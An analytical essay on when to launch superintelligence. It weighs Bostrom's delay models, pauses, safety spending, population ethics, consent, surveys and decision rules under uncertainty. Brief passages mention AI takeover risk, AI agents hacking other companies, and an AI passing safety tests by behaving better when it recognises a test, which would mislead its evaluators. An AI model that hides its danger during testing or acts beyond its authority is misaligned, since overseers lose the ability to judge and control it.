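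Bostrom's own model supports a long delay if supporters of delay are right about the danger. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 35.5 years. If it falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait is 58 years, or 825 years with a 3% discount rate. If it never falls, the best choice is never to launch. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence would be and whether ordinary safety research can make it safer.

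If the risk is slightly lower, at 95%, and never falls, the result reverses and Bostrom's simplest model favours launching at once, because the break-even risk is 97%. Haggstrom finds this kind of conclusion unacceptable. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a chance to live to 1,000, but he offers no survey to support this. The health studies Bostrom uses suggest that people would accept much larger risks, but those studies cover ordinary lifespans and people's choices about their own treatment.

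Haggstrom's main objection is about consent, since individuals could not opt out of a launch. Requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so Haggstrom asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". When a reader raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that someone can analyse the trade-offs without deciding who should make the choice. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't answer Haggstrom's demand, because a launch could raise everyone's expected lifespan and still be wrong if most people had refused it.

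Haggstrom also worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage people who already want to move fast, above all Amodei. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes many ways AI could go badly wrong, yet insists on developing more capable systems. Haggstrom accuses him of dismissing, without a detailed rebuttal, the main argument that misaligned AI would seek power. Bostrom says his paper does not support any particular policy.

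### How a pause could backfire

Even if a well-run pause would be worthwhile, a pause could go wrong in practice. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen, and a reader who favours a pause responded to most of them. The table gives the most important ones.

| Bostrom's concern | The reader's reply |
|---|---|
| An early pause seems pointless, so people are less willing to pause later | This might have been true in 2023 but is unlikely in 2026 |
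| Work continues in secret, in the military or in less cooperative countries | That would be a failed pause |
| Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends | A successful pause would stop that research too |
| Enforcement requires a powerful control system that could become totalitarian | Governments already control nuclear material without this, and large data centres are no harder to control |
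| People face other dangers for longer, which advanced AI could have reduced | More advanced AI might add to those dangers instead |
| A temporary pause becomes permanent | It would end once the world agreed that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking |

Anyone deciding whether to attempt a pause has to allow for the chance that it fails, which several of these replies leave out. Suppose a successful pause would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, while a failed one would raise it to 25% by pushing development into secret. An attempt would then lower the average risk only if its chance of success were above one in three, and counting the deaths during the delay would raise that threshold.

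Making a pause stricter solves some of these problems and worsens others. To prevent a sudden leap afterwards, governments would have to restrict large data centres and also research on chips and algorithms. Such research is much easier to hide than a data centre, so enforcement would be more intrusive than controls on nuclear material. A worldwide ban would also be more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

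Bostrom thinks the risks of a pause depend largely on who imposes it. He is most favourable to a pause by the leading developer, which could use its lead over competitors to test a system before deploying it. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. In the multiphase scenario above, a pause of 3.6 months would cut the risk by 30%, and a year's pause by about 43%. But Bostrom puts the present lead at only a few months, and a pause achieves little if the rival then launches something more dangerous.

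A government moratorium could last longer, but it might exempt military projects or turn into paperwork that doesn't make AI safer. An international ban could prevent both problems, but it would need stronger enforcement and be more likely to become permanent. Bostrom also describes a more limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

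Governments could also limit risk directly instead of setting a date. The AI Futures Project has suggested a limit of 1% a month, which would still allow one company to run a 16% risk of an AI takeover over 18 months. If a takeover killed half of all people, the expected share killed would be 8%, about the share who will die over the next ten years anyway. By this count, a delay of several years would be worthwhile if it removed that risk. Such a limit also requires measuring the risk, which nobody can yet do reliably.

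### Spending more on safety

Spending more on safety research could reduce the risk without a longer delay. In the main example with real death rates, launching on the best date gives an expected lifespan of about 1,200 years. If more research made the risk fall by 20% a year instead of 10%, the best wait would shorten from nine years to about seven and a half, and the risk at launch would fall from 8% to 4%. Expected lifespan would rise to about 1,270 years, a gain almost as large as the gain from launching on the best date instead of today.

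*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates the value of research to reduce that risk. If a life is valued at about $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, this is 5% to 6% of GDP a year. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

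The 5% is the most that removing the whole risk would be worth. How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. Jones derives a formula for the best share of GDP, s:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 1% for δ, 180 for V and 0.01 for η, the result is about 1.8% of GDP.

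Jones's full model starts with a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. When Jones varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, although it was zero in a third of them. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these figures. In the abstract of the later working-paper version, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

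But the 15.8% doesn't fit the paper's own value of life. Under those assumptions, spending a whole year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to compare the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years' spending, and so to understate the cost of safety tenfold. If this is corrected and the other assumptions are kept, the best amount to spend on a 1% risk is zero. Spending 15.8% of GDP would be right for a 10% risk, and about 8% for a 5% risk.

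Safety research could still be a good investment despite the corrected result. Nobody knows how much risk a given amount of money would remove, and the first projects could be far more effective than Jones assumes. Spending 0.1% of American GDP on safety research for one year would cost $85 per person. At $10 million per life, that would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 120,000.

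In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest heavily in reducing the danger but points out that governments spend much less on comparable risks. The best example is defence against asteroids, which could also kill people in every country. NASA showed in 2022 that it could deflect one. Chevalier estimates that the American programme lowered the risk of a strike devastating the United States by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. In a population of 340 million, that averts about 4,000 expected deaths, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's equivalent figure is $7.5 million.

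This low spending isn't due to public opposition, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or that they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. AI risk could be even harder to judge, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path while estimates of AI risk are subjective. Chevalier's comparison shows how little governments are likely to spend, but it is weak evidence about how much they should spend.

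Countries also have an incentive to let others pay for safety. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and most other countries spend almost nothing, although they benefit too. Countries could likewise leave AI safety research to others. If the United States restricted its own AI companies to reduce risk, other countries could also profit by developing AI faster, which might cancel out some of the reduction.

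## Whose years of life count

The calculations of the best launch date count only people alive now. Counting everyone who might ever live can reverse the result, even if the danger of AI and the number of deaths each day stay the same. People alive today also have conflicting interests, because a launch date that suits an 80-year-old can be a bad bet for a 20-year-old.

### Future generations

Bostrom also made the best-known argument for putting safety before speed. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. With about 10¹³ stars and 10 billion people around each, it could hold 10²³ people at a time. Every second of delay in settling it would therefore lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

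On the impersonal view, reducing the risk that humanity never settles space matters far more than settling it sooner, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay lasts years or decades. If humanity's future could last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years (1% of a billion). Nearly any cut in existential risk is therefore worth a realistic delay.

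The 2026 paper adopts the person-affecting view and often favours speed. This is consistent with the 2003 paper, which says that someone who counts only existing people should put more emphasis on speed and weigh deaths from old age against the risk of extinction.

Suppose delaying advanced AI by ten years would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, and people would live another 1,400 years after a successful launch. For people alive now, the delay lowers expected lifespan from 1,260 years to about 1,180, because roughly 8% of them die during it. For someone who counts all future people, the benefit of the same delay is about a million times the loss. The two views conflict this sharply only if AI can stop ageing, because if it added just 20 years of life, people alive now would lose almost nothing from the delay.

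Few people seem to value possible lives as the impersonal argument requires. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey of 198 Britons, 69% of whom preferred a world of 2 million people living 100 years to one of 64 million living 75 years. The larger population would live 24 times as many years in total.

### Would AI successors count?

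Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that the usual case for delay depends on the value of unborn generations, and that the argument from astronomical waste doesn't fit AI. Unlike an asteroid, which might leave the Earth lifeless, an AI that killed everyone would still exist and could settle the galaxies itself. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be terrible for the 8 billion people alive, but the future would lose its value only if the AI successors had little or no value.

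If the main loss is those 8 billion lives, it has to be weighed against the lives AI could save. Barnett adds that any AI capable of killing everyone would also be capable of transforming medicine. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. The figures above support this position for people alive now, since the one-year delay would add about 130 years to their expected lifespan. But Barnett estimates that nearly a billion people would die in a decade of delay, when the likely number is about 680 million.

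On the impersonal view, the replacement argument works only under the strong assumption that an AI civilisation would be almost exactly as valuable as a human one, or more valuable. Let v be the value of an AI civilisation as a fraction of the value of a human one. Cutting the risk of replacement by one percentage point is then worth (1 − v) × 10 million years of delay. Even if v is 0.99, that is 100,000 years, so a ten-year delay that achieved this cut would be worthwhile. Nobody knows what v is, and if it were above 1, the same reasoning would favour replacing humanity.

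Critics of this kind of argument think AI systems would probably care about different things from people, so a universe controlled by AI would be worse by human standards. They also think anyone who claims that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one should provide evidence. Another common reply is that AI systems may not be conscious, in which case their civilisation might contain no one whose life mattered. Barnett sees no reason why only biological brains should produce moral value.

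Barnett's stronger point is that a ten-year delay would change the far future very little if AI would take control eventually anyway. Barnett also doubts that anyone can predict effects over billions of years, since experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty years. One reader, Charlie Guthmann, replied that some broad outcomes are easier to predict. Someone who knew five million years ago that humans would evolve might have guessed that they would become dominant and that chimpanzees would decline. Extinction is also permanent, unlike the effects of most policies.

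Much of Barnett's case rests on factual claims rather than on whose lives count. Barnett thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delaying it would hardly reduce the risk, partly because today's models seem ethical in most conversations. But such conversations are weak evidence of how more capable systems will behave, and AI agents at OpenAI hacked other companies in 2026.

A case for caution can rest on the interests of people alive today. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that Americans have about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster within a decade, roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident. They argue that this risk alone justifies much more spending on prevention. Their figure is probably too high, because it treats Ord's 10% estimate of existential catastrophe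 from AI as the chance that at least 5 billion people die. Their argument supports spending on safety better than it supports delaying AI, since spending doesn't make existing people wait for treatments.

### A 97% risk, or 97% of people

One reader of Bostrom's paper pointed out that the break-even formula gives the same result for a 97% chance that AI kills everyone and a launch certain to kill 97% of people. If the surviving 3% lived another 1,400 years, the average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the baseline of 40, so the launch would pass the test even though most people would presumably find it monstrous.

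The reader argued that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse than certainly killing 97% of people, for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the surviving 3% could rebuild. Someone who rejects the certain killing should therefore reject the gamble too.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out the diminishing value of extra years and how gains and losses fall on different people.

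Diminishing value doesn't answer the objection. If chance decides who survives, each person has a 97% risk of death and a 3% chance of a very long life in both cases, so any measure of individual prospects rates both cases the same. With Bostrom's middle estimate of diminishing value, the break-even risk falls to 93%, and the reader could repeat the argument at that level.

A better answer is that the two cases distribute years of life differently. The certain killing gives a few people vast lives and everyone else nothing, whereas in the gamble everyone shares the same fate. Someone who cares about equal outcomes can therefore consistently prefer the gamble. Bostrom also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. That distinction is more convincing for a government that declines to ban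 AI than for a company that launches a system it knows could kill everyone.

The reader also showed that the problem remains in the more complicated models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's timing rule favours launching once the risk reaches 32%. With real death rates, it favours launching after about 19 years, when the risk is just under 20%. The equivalent policy with certain rather than risked deaths would kill nearly a fifth of humanity. Bostrom is right that the formula alone doesn't justify a launch, but he doesn't fully explain why people should find the gamble more acceptable than the killing.

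### Old and young, sick and healthy

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about nine years, averaged over everyone alive. The next table applies the same rule to individuals. It uses American death rates, which rise with age, and assumes that anyone who survives the launch lives another 1,400 years.

| Person | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Aged 20 | About 23 years |
| Aged 50 | About 10 years |
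| Aged 70 | Under 2 years |
| Aged 80 | None |
| Any age, with a disease that kills a quarter of patients each year | None |

If a cure arrives with the launch, the person with the fatal disease would gain from an immediate launch at any risk below about 70%.

Bostrom adds that people whose lives are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Concern for others can favor either waiting or launching early. An old woman might want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren might accept more risk for her sake. Bostrom thinks these effects roughly cancel out.

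### Priority to the worse off

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor gain most from it. He says that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

The extra weight may have to be large to change a decision. In the earlier example of a launch with a 50% risk and a 20-year gain, an 85-year-old gains nearly 7 years of expected life and a 20-year-old loses about 20. If a planner were choosing for only these two people, the launch would be worthwhile only if a year for the 85-year-old counted about three times as much as a year for the 20-year-old.

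The weighting also depends on what makes someone worse off.

| Measure of who is worse off | Who gets priority | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest years left | The old | Earlier |
| Fewest years lived so far | The young | Later |
| Shortest total lifespan | Depends on medical progress | Unclear |
| Less than about 70 years of life | The young | Much later |

Bostrom rejects counting only the years people have already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill them both at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it. Counting total lifespan treats the two equally, since both would otherwise die at 30.

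Bostrom thinks that total lifespan also favours an earlier launch in rich countries, because young people will benefit from decades of medical progress and people around 80 will have the shortest lives. The American life table gives this little support. A 20-year-old can expect to live to about 80, and someone who is already 80 can expect to live to 89. If death rates fall by 1.2% a year, as the UN's projections imply, the 20-year-old can still expect to live to only about 88. People in middle age would then have the shortest expected lives, at about 86, so Bostrom's conclusion requires faster progress than the UN's projections imply.

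### The "full cup"

A person might also think that a life is full at about 70, so dying earlier is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and agrees that it would make the best launch date much later, because success would be worth less and the young would risk losing years that still count, while the old would have little to gain.

A 20-year-old American can expect to live about 47 of the 50 years between 20 and 70. If only those years count, even a perfect treatment would add only about 3 years. The break-even risk for that person then falls from 96% to about 6%, unless AI also makes life better.

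Bostrom thinks people are drawn to this view because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which successful AI might prevent. Survey evidence supports him. *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (Donner, Fortney and colleagues, 2016) found that people want much longer lives when they can be sure of good health. *Bridging expectations and science* reports that 79.7% of respondents wanted to live past 120 and 53.1% wanted to live indefinitely if guaranteed physical and mental health. Without the guarantee, 65.3% preferred to stop at 85.

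### Consent

Developers could answer Haggstrom's objection about consent by arguing that people would agree to a risk that raised their expected lifespan. But a surgeon who operates on someone who has refused acts wrongly, even if the operation was a good bet. People may also have good reasons to refuse that expected lifespan doesn't measure, such as concern for future generations. Developers aren't neutral judges either, since success could bring them profit and glory that nobody else would share.

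Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it. An 80-year-old who would accept the risk of a launch may die while others wait. Many people would see a difference between delaying and launching, because that person would have died of old age anyway, while a launch creates a new danger. But if both choices needed everyone's consent, neither would be permissible. This is a reason to decide collectively, such as by the majority consent that Haggstrom asks for, rather than leave the choice to whichever company develops the technology first.

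Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments shouldn't demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now for tiny cuts in extinction risk, because most voters care only somewhat about whether future generations exist. By the same reasoning, governments shouldn't let companies launch an AI that imposes a large risk of extinction on voters who don't want to take it, even if the launch would raise their expected lifespan.

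### What people say they would accept

No published survey seems to have measured how much extinction risk a representative sample would accept for a longer life. Visitors to the website *Should we build ASI* can vote in an imaginary global referendum. If a majority votes yes, there is a 90% chance that everyone becomes rich and can live as long as they like, and a 10% chance that everyone dies. By the break-even formula, that gamble is easily worth accepting.

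Medical studies have measured how much risk patients accept for smaller gains. In *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, chose between treatments with different risks. Those willing to trade risk for benefit would accept up to an 8% chance of dying from the treatment to get five years without a relapse instead of three. If a relapse meant death, a 40% risk would leave their expected years of life unchanged. Patients usually survive a relapse, so comparing the two figures exaggerates their caution. However, the 8% excludes patients unwilling to make that trade.

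Americans are cautious even about treatments for ageing itself. In *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, McKeever (2026) reports that 61% of 1,000 adults would stop their biological age at a particular year if they could. But after learning of risks such as cancer, 48% wanted trials to go ahead only with extreme caution, and 13% wanted them to go ahead rapidly.

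The same contrast is stronger for superintelligence. In informal online polls described in *My hobby running deranged surveys*, 66% of Americans said they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, but only 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea and 75% thought it was a bad one. These were separate questions, so the answers don't show whether people would support superintelligence if it were the only way to get the longer life.

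Most Americans also want AI to develop more slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults think AI is moving too fast, 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow. The pollster's own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

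Opinion may have changed less than it seems. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of people in a different survey said AI was developing too fast and 2.5% said too slowly. But 19% were uncertain, so about 60% of those who gave an opinion said too fast.

Young people seem more worried about extinction than old people, as we would expect given that they have more years to lose. In an older YouGov poll, 62% of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 or over. The younger group was also more than twice as likely to expect humanity to end within ten years, which may also explain some of the difference.

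## Deciding when the numbers are deeply uncertain

Estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and nobody knows whether AI could stop ageing. This is deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the model or on the probabilities to put in it. An expected lifespan calculated from such inputs can depend almost entirely on one guess, even if the arithmetic is correct.

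### How one guess can dominate

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a successful superintelligence would let people live another 1,400 years, and a 90% chance that it would add nothing to the 40 years they have left. Average remaining life after a success is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, so the break-even risk is 1 − 40/176, or 77%. Only the 10% changes in the next table.

| Chance that success brings 1,400 years | Break-even risk | Break-even risk with 3% discounting |
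|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |

No existing evidence can distinguish a 1% chance from a 10% chance, yet the choice between them changes the acceptable risk by a factor of three. Discounting future years reduces this effect because most of the extra years are centuries away.

The average can also be high when few futures bring a long life. At a 70% risk of extinction, launching gives an average of 53 years (0.3 × 176), which beats the baseline of 40, but people get the 1,400 years in only three of 100 possible futures. Ignoring all chances below some cutoff, such as 5%, would avoid this result, but the cutoff would be arbitrary and would also mean ignoring a 3% chance of extinction.

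Gains and dangers are also linked, because both grow with AI's capabilities. Jones writes that the futures in which AI raises living standards most are also the ones in which it seems most likely to pose an existential risk. A modeller who averages the gain and the risk separately, then multiplies them, misses this link. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of being powerful enough to stop ageing, and in that case a 90% chance of killing everyone. Otherwise it is harmless and adds nothing. The average risk is 9% and the average life after a success is 176 years, which seems to give 0.91 × 176 = 160 years. The correct figure is only 50 years, because the long lives come in the same futures as the danger:

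0.1 × 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 50

### When disagreement about the risk matters

In a one-time choice between launching and never launching, only the average risk matters. Suppose half of all experts put the risk at 2% and half at 50%, and each half is equally likely to be right. If success gives people 60 years, launching gives an average of 0.74 × 60 ≈ 44 years, the same as if every expert had said 26%. The spread makes no difference because each extra percentage point of risk lowers the average by the same number of years.

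The spread in risk estimates matters a great deal if society can find out which estimate is right before it acts. It would then launch if the risk were 2%, giving people 59 years, and refuse if it were 50%, leaving them with 40. The average is 49 years, five more than from launching without knowing. Even at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, which is too high, a definitive answer would be worth waiting up to 30 years for.

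Information has no value if it can't change the decision. If success brings 1,400 years of life, launching beats never launching whether the risk is 2% or 50%, so learning which figure is right adds nothing to expected lifespan if the only choice is whether to launch. It could still change the best launch date.

Uncertainty about safety progress matters even when nobody can learn more. Suppose the risk will fall by either 1% or 19% a year, with equal odds. After ten years, an average of 51% of the original risk remains. If the risk fell at the average rate of 10% a year, 35% would remain. A modeller who uses the average rate therefore overestimates how much safety a delay buys.

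### Three options in four cases

The next table shows expected years of life in four cases, calculated with Bostrom's timing formula. The risk falls by 10% a year in each case.

| Case | Launch now | Wait ten years | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (50%), large gain (1,400 years) | 700 | 909 | 40 |
| Low risk (2%), large gain | 1,372 | 1,092 | 40 |
| High risk, small gain (60 years) | 30 | 47 | 40 |
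| Low risk, small gain | 59 | 55 | 40 |

In every row, waiting beats never launching, so choosing between those two doesn't require probabilities. Launching now is best when the risk is low, and waiting is best when it is high.

People who can't agree on probabilities can still use a decision rule that doesn't need them. Under the worst-case rule, or maximin, they choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Under the regret rule, or minimax regret, they calculate how far each option falls short of the best one in each scenario, then choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. For example, if the risk is low and the gain is large, waiting falls short by 280 years (1,372 − 1,092).

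| | Launch now | Wait ten years | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result | 30 | 47 | 40 |
| Largest regret | 209 | 280 | 1,332 |
| Worst result, real death rates | 33 | 54 | 45 |
| Largest regret, real death rates | about 370 | about 80 | about 1,330 |

At Bostrom's death rate, 22% of people die during the ten years, and the worst-case rule favours waiting while the regret rule favours launching now. At real death rates, about 8% die and both rules favour waiting. The rules disagreed because of an error in the death rate, which demographers can measure.

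### Objections to each rule

The worst-case rule can be far too cautious because it ignores how likely the worst case is. The worst result of almost any operation is death, so a patient who followed the rule would refuse surgery even if the chance of dying were one in a million.

The result of the rule also depends on which cases the modeller includes. Suppose someone adds a case in which the risk stays at 50% and the gain is small. In that case, launching now gives 30 years, waiting gives 32 and never launching gives 40. Applying the rule then means never launching, even if everyone thinks the new case is very unlikely.

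The regret rule is less cautious, but it also depends on which cases are listed. Suppose the first table had a fifth case with a 90% risk and a large gain, in which launching now would give 140 years and waiting would give 757. The largest regret from launching now would rise from 209 years to 617, and the rule would favour waiting.

Measuring regret in years also lets one guess dominate the result again, because the rows with a small gain hardly affect it. As a percentage of the best available lifespan, the largest regret is 37% for launching now and 20% for waiting. The rule then favours waiting even at the 2.5% death rate, though neither measure of regret is clearly right.

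Another method replaces single probabilities with ranges. In the first table, waiting is better whenever the chance of the high-risk case is above 57% if the gain is large, or above 17% if it is small. Whatever the gain, someone who puts that chance between 60% and 80% should therefore wait, and someone who puts it between 5% and 15% should launch. With real death rates, the thresholds for waiting fall to about 18% and 3%. This method often gives no answer when the range is wide, and nobody knows enough to justify a narrow one.

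Robust decision making starts from the options instead of the probabilities. Analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of scenarios, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and then try to improve it. RAND's comparison of launch dates for driverless cars across 500 scenarios is an example.

An analyst might ask which options achieve at least 75% of the best available lifespan in all four cases here. Waiting does, but launching now fails when the risk is high and the gain is small. The 75% threshold is arbitrary, and at 85% waiting would fail too. Counting the scenarios in which an option succeeds also implicitly treats them as equally likely.

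The method is most useful for finding better options. For example, waiting does worst when the risk turns out to be low and the gain large, so an improved plan would wait but launch early if evidence showed that the risk was low.

### Learning from time or from use

How much we learn from a delay depends on where the evidence comes from. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that it comes with time alone. In its model, a new technology grows faster than the old one but may cause a disaster, after which some industries can't stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

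In the numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

Counterintuitively, a more productive technology should therefore spread more slowly, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities, and a short delay loses little when the benefits grow almost as fast as people discount them. This result holds only if the damage is large. If people could prevent misuse, faster adoption could be best.

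The model fits superintelligence poorly. It measures harm in lost output and doesn't count people who die while waiting for medical advances. Ten uneventful years without superintelligence would also provide almost no evidence about whether it is safe, unless researchers used the time to study similar systems.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers harms that people discover only by using a technology. Suppose using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and there is a chance μ that it also does damage of 4. Without learning, AI is worth using only if μ is below 25%. But widespread use in the first period would reveal the damage, and people could then stop. If the second period counts 90% as much as the first, the total value is

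1 − 4μ + 0.9 × (1 − μ)

This is positive as long as μ is below 39%. At a μ of 35%, people should accept an expected loss at first in order to learn. (The general formula in the paper has a minus sign that should be a plus, and would put the limit at 61%.)

How learning affects the best speed of AI adoption depends on whether people can undo adoption. Here, optimists are people who would expect a net benefit from using AI even without learning more, and pessimists are those who would not.

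| How people discover harm | If they can stop using AI | If they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Faster | Slower for optimists, sometimes faster for pessimists |
| By testing it in a laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Hospital alerts and driverless cars belong in the top left cell, since a hospital can switch off a bad alert. An AI that could kill everyone belongs in the right column, and laboratory tests are the only acceptable way to learn about that danger. Gans's argument for faster adoption doesn't extend to extinction, because it mainly concerns harms such as job losses and misinformation.

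*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In the paper's model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back, and it cares less than society does about the harm, or more about the gains. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants. An adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period, gives the regulator the best guarantee against the worst case. The regulator raises the cap as evidence of safety arrives and stops raising it if the evidence is bad.

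The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself. A company with no extra information can then do no worse for society than the regulator would. A company that knows more may choose to go slower, which lets it stop later if bad news arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this caution never makes society worse off on average. Among the rules with this guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator has no reason to abandon later.

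The speed limit protects against uncertainty about the company, but not against disagreement about how likely the technology is to be harmful. The regulator and the company start with the same probability of harm, and the right limit depends on that probability. A regulator who starts at 2% would set a much looser limit than one who starts at 50%.

### Launching when tests pass

In Bostrom's most realistic model, the decision-maker launches AGI once the evidence is good enough, rather than on a fixed date. When AGI first exists, its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Researchers then make it safer and run a new test each time they cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a risk of r fails each test with probability r. After each result, the decision-maker updates the probabilities of the seven risk levels and chooses whether to launch or keep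 working.

A few tests can change the estimate considerably. The table shows the average risk after each one.

| Tests completed | Average risk without test results | Average risk if every test passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 24% |
| 2 | 32% | 13% |
| 3 | 26% | 9% |

If the system failed the first test, the average risk would rise from 40% to 64%. In the scenario described earlier, in which the risk falls by 70% a year at first and then more slowly, the three tests would come about 2, 7 and 20 months after AGI became available. A system has a 43% chance of passing all three.

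The best policy usually leads to a short delay. Systems that aren't very dangerous typically launch within a year or two, while more dangerous ones keep failing the tests and launch later. A fixed launch date can't adjust to the danger in this way. The tests separate terrible systems from passable ones, but they are poor at finer distinctions. A system with a constant 10% risk would pass three tests in a row 73% of the time, and one with a 20% risk 51% of the time.

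The model's main weakness is its assumption that dangerous systems tend to fail tests, even though an AI may behave better when it recognises a test. If systems at the two highest risk levels always passed, the average risk after three passes would be 24% instead of 9%, almost the same as with no tests. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to delay when a system fails.

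### Promising both a risk limit and a deadline

Governments may want to promise both that AI will stay below some level of danger and that safety rules will not delay it for long. The economist Li Gan examines when a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Safety knowledge reduces the danger of every later AI system.

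The numerical example starts from the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff, which carries a 75% risk of losing control over AI. The regulator caps three companies' combined risk at about 4.9% a month and does not let any stage of development arrive more than 12 months late.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as risky as this limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity that Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's judgments, for a total of about 17 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule can meet both the risk limit and the 30-month deadline.

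In one plan that can work, the company spends the first year entirely on safety, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The company keeps both promises under this plan if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the original example. Between 57% and 69%, nobody knows whether any plan would work.

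In exchange for the extra safety, customers get no service from the company for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of its services over five years. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, a plan with 7.5 months of learning would reduce that loss to 4.1%, also with a risk of about 8%.

The monthly limit still allows a high total risk. A risk of 4.9% a month compounds to 77% over 30 months, slightly more than the risk at full speed. The 8% figure comes from a plan that stays well below the limit for most of that time.

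Rules that only slow development can increase the danger. If safety research achieved nothing, reserving most computing power for customers and safety would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer. Such rules fix the delay and let the risk vary, whereas a limit on risk would extend the delay from 12 months to 25 if safety research were half as productive as assumed.

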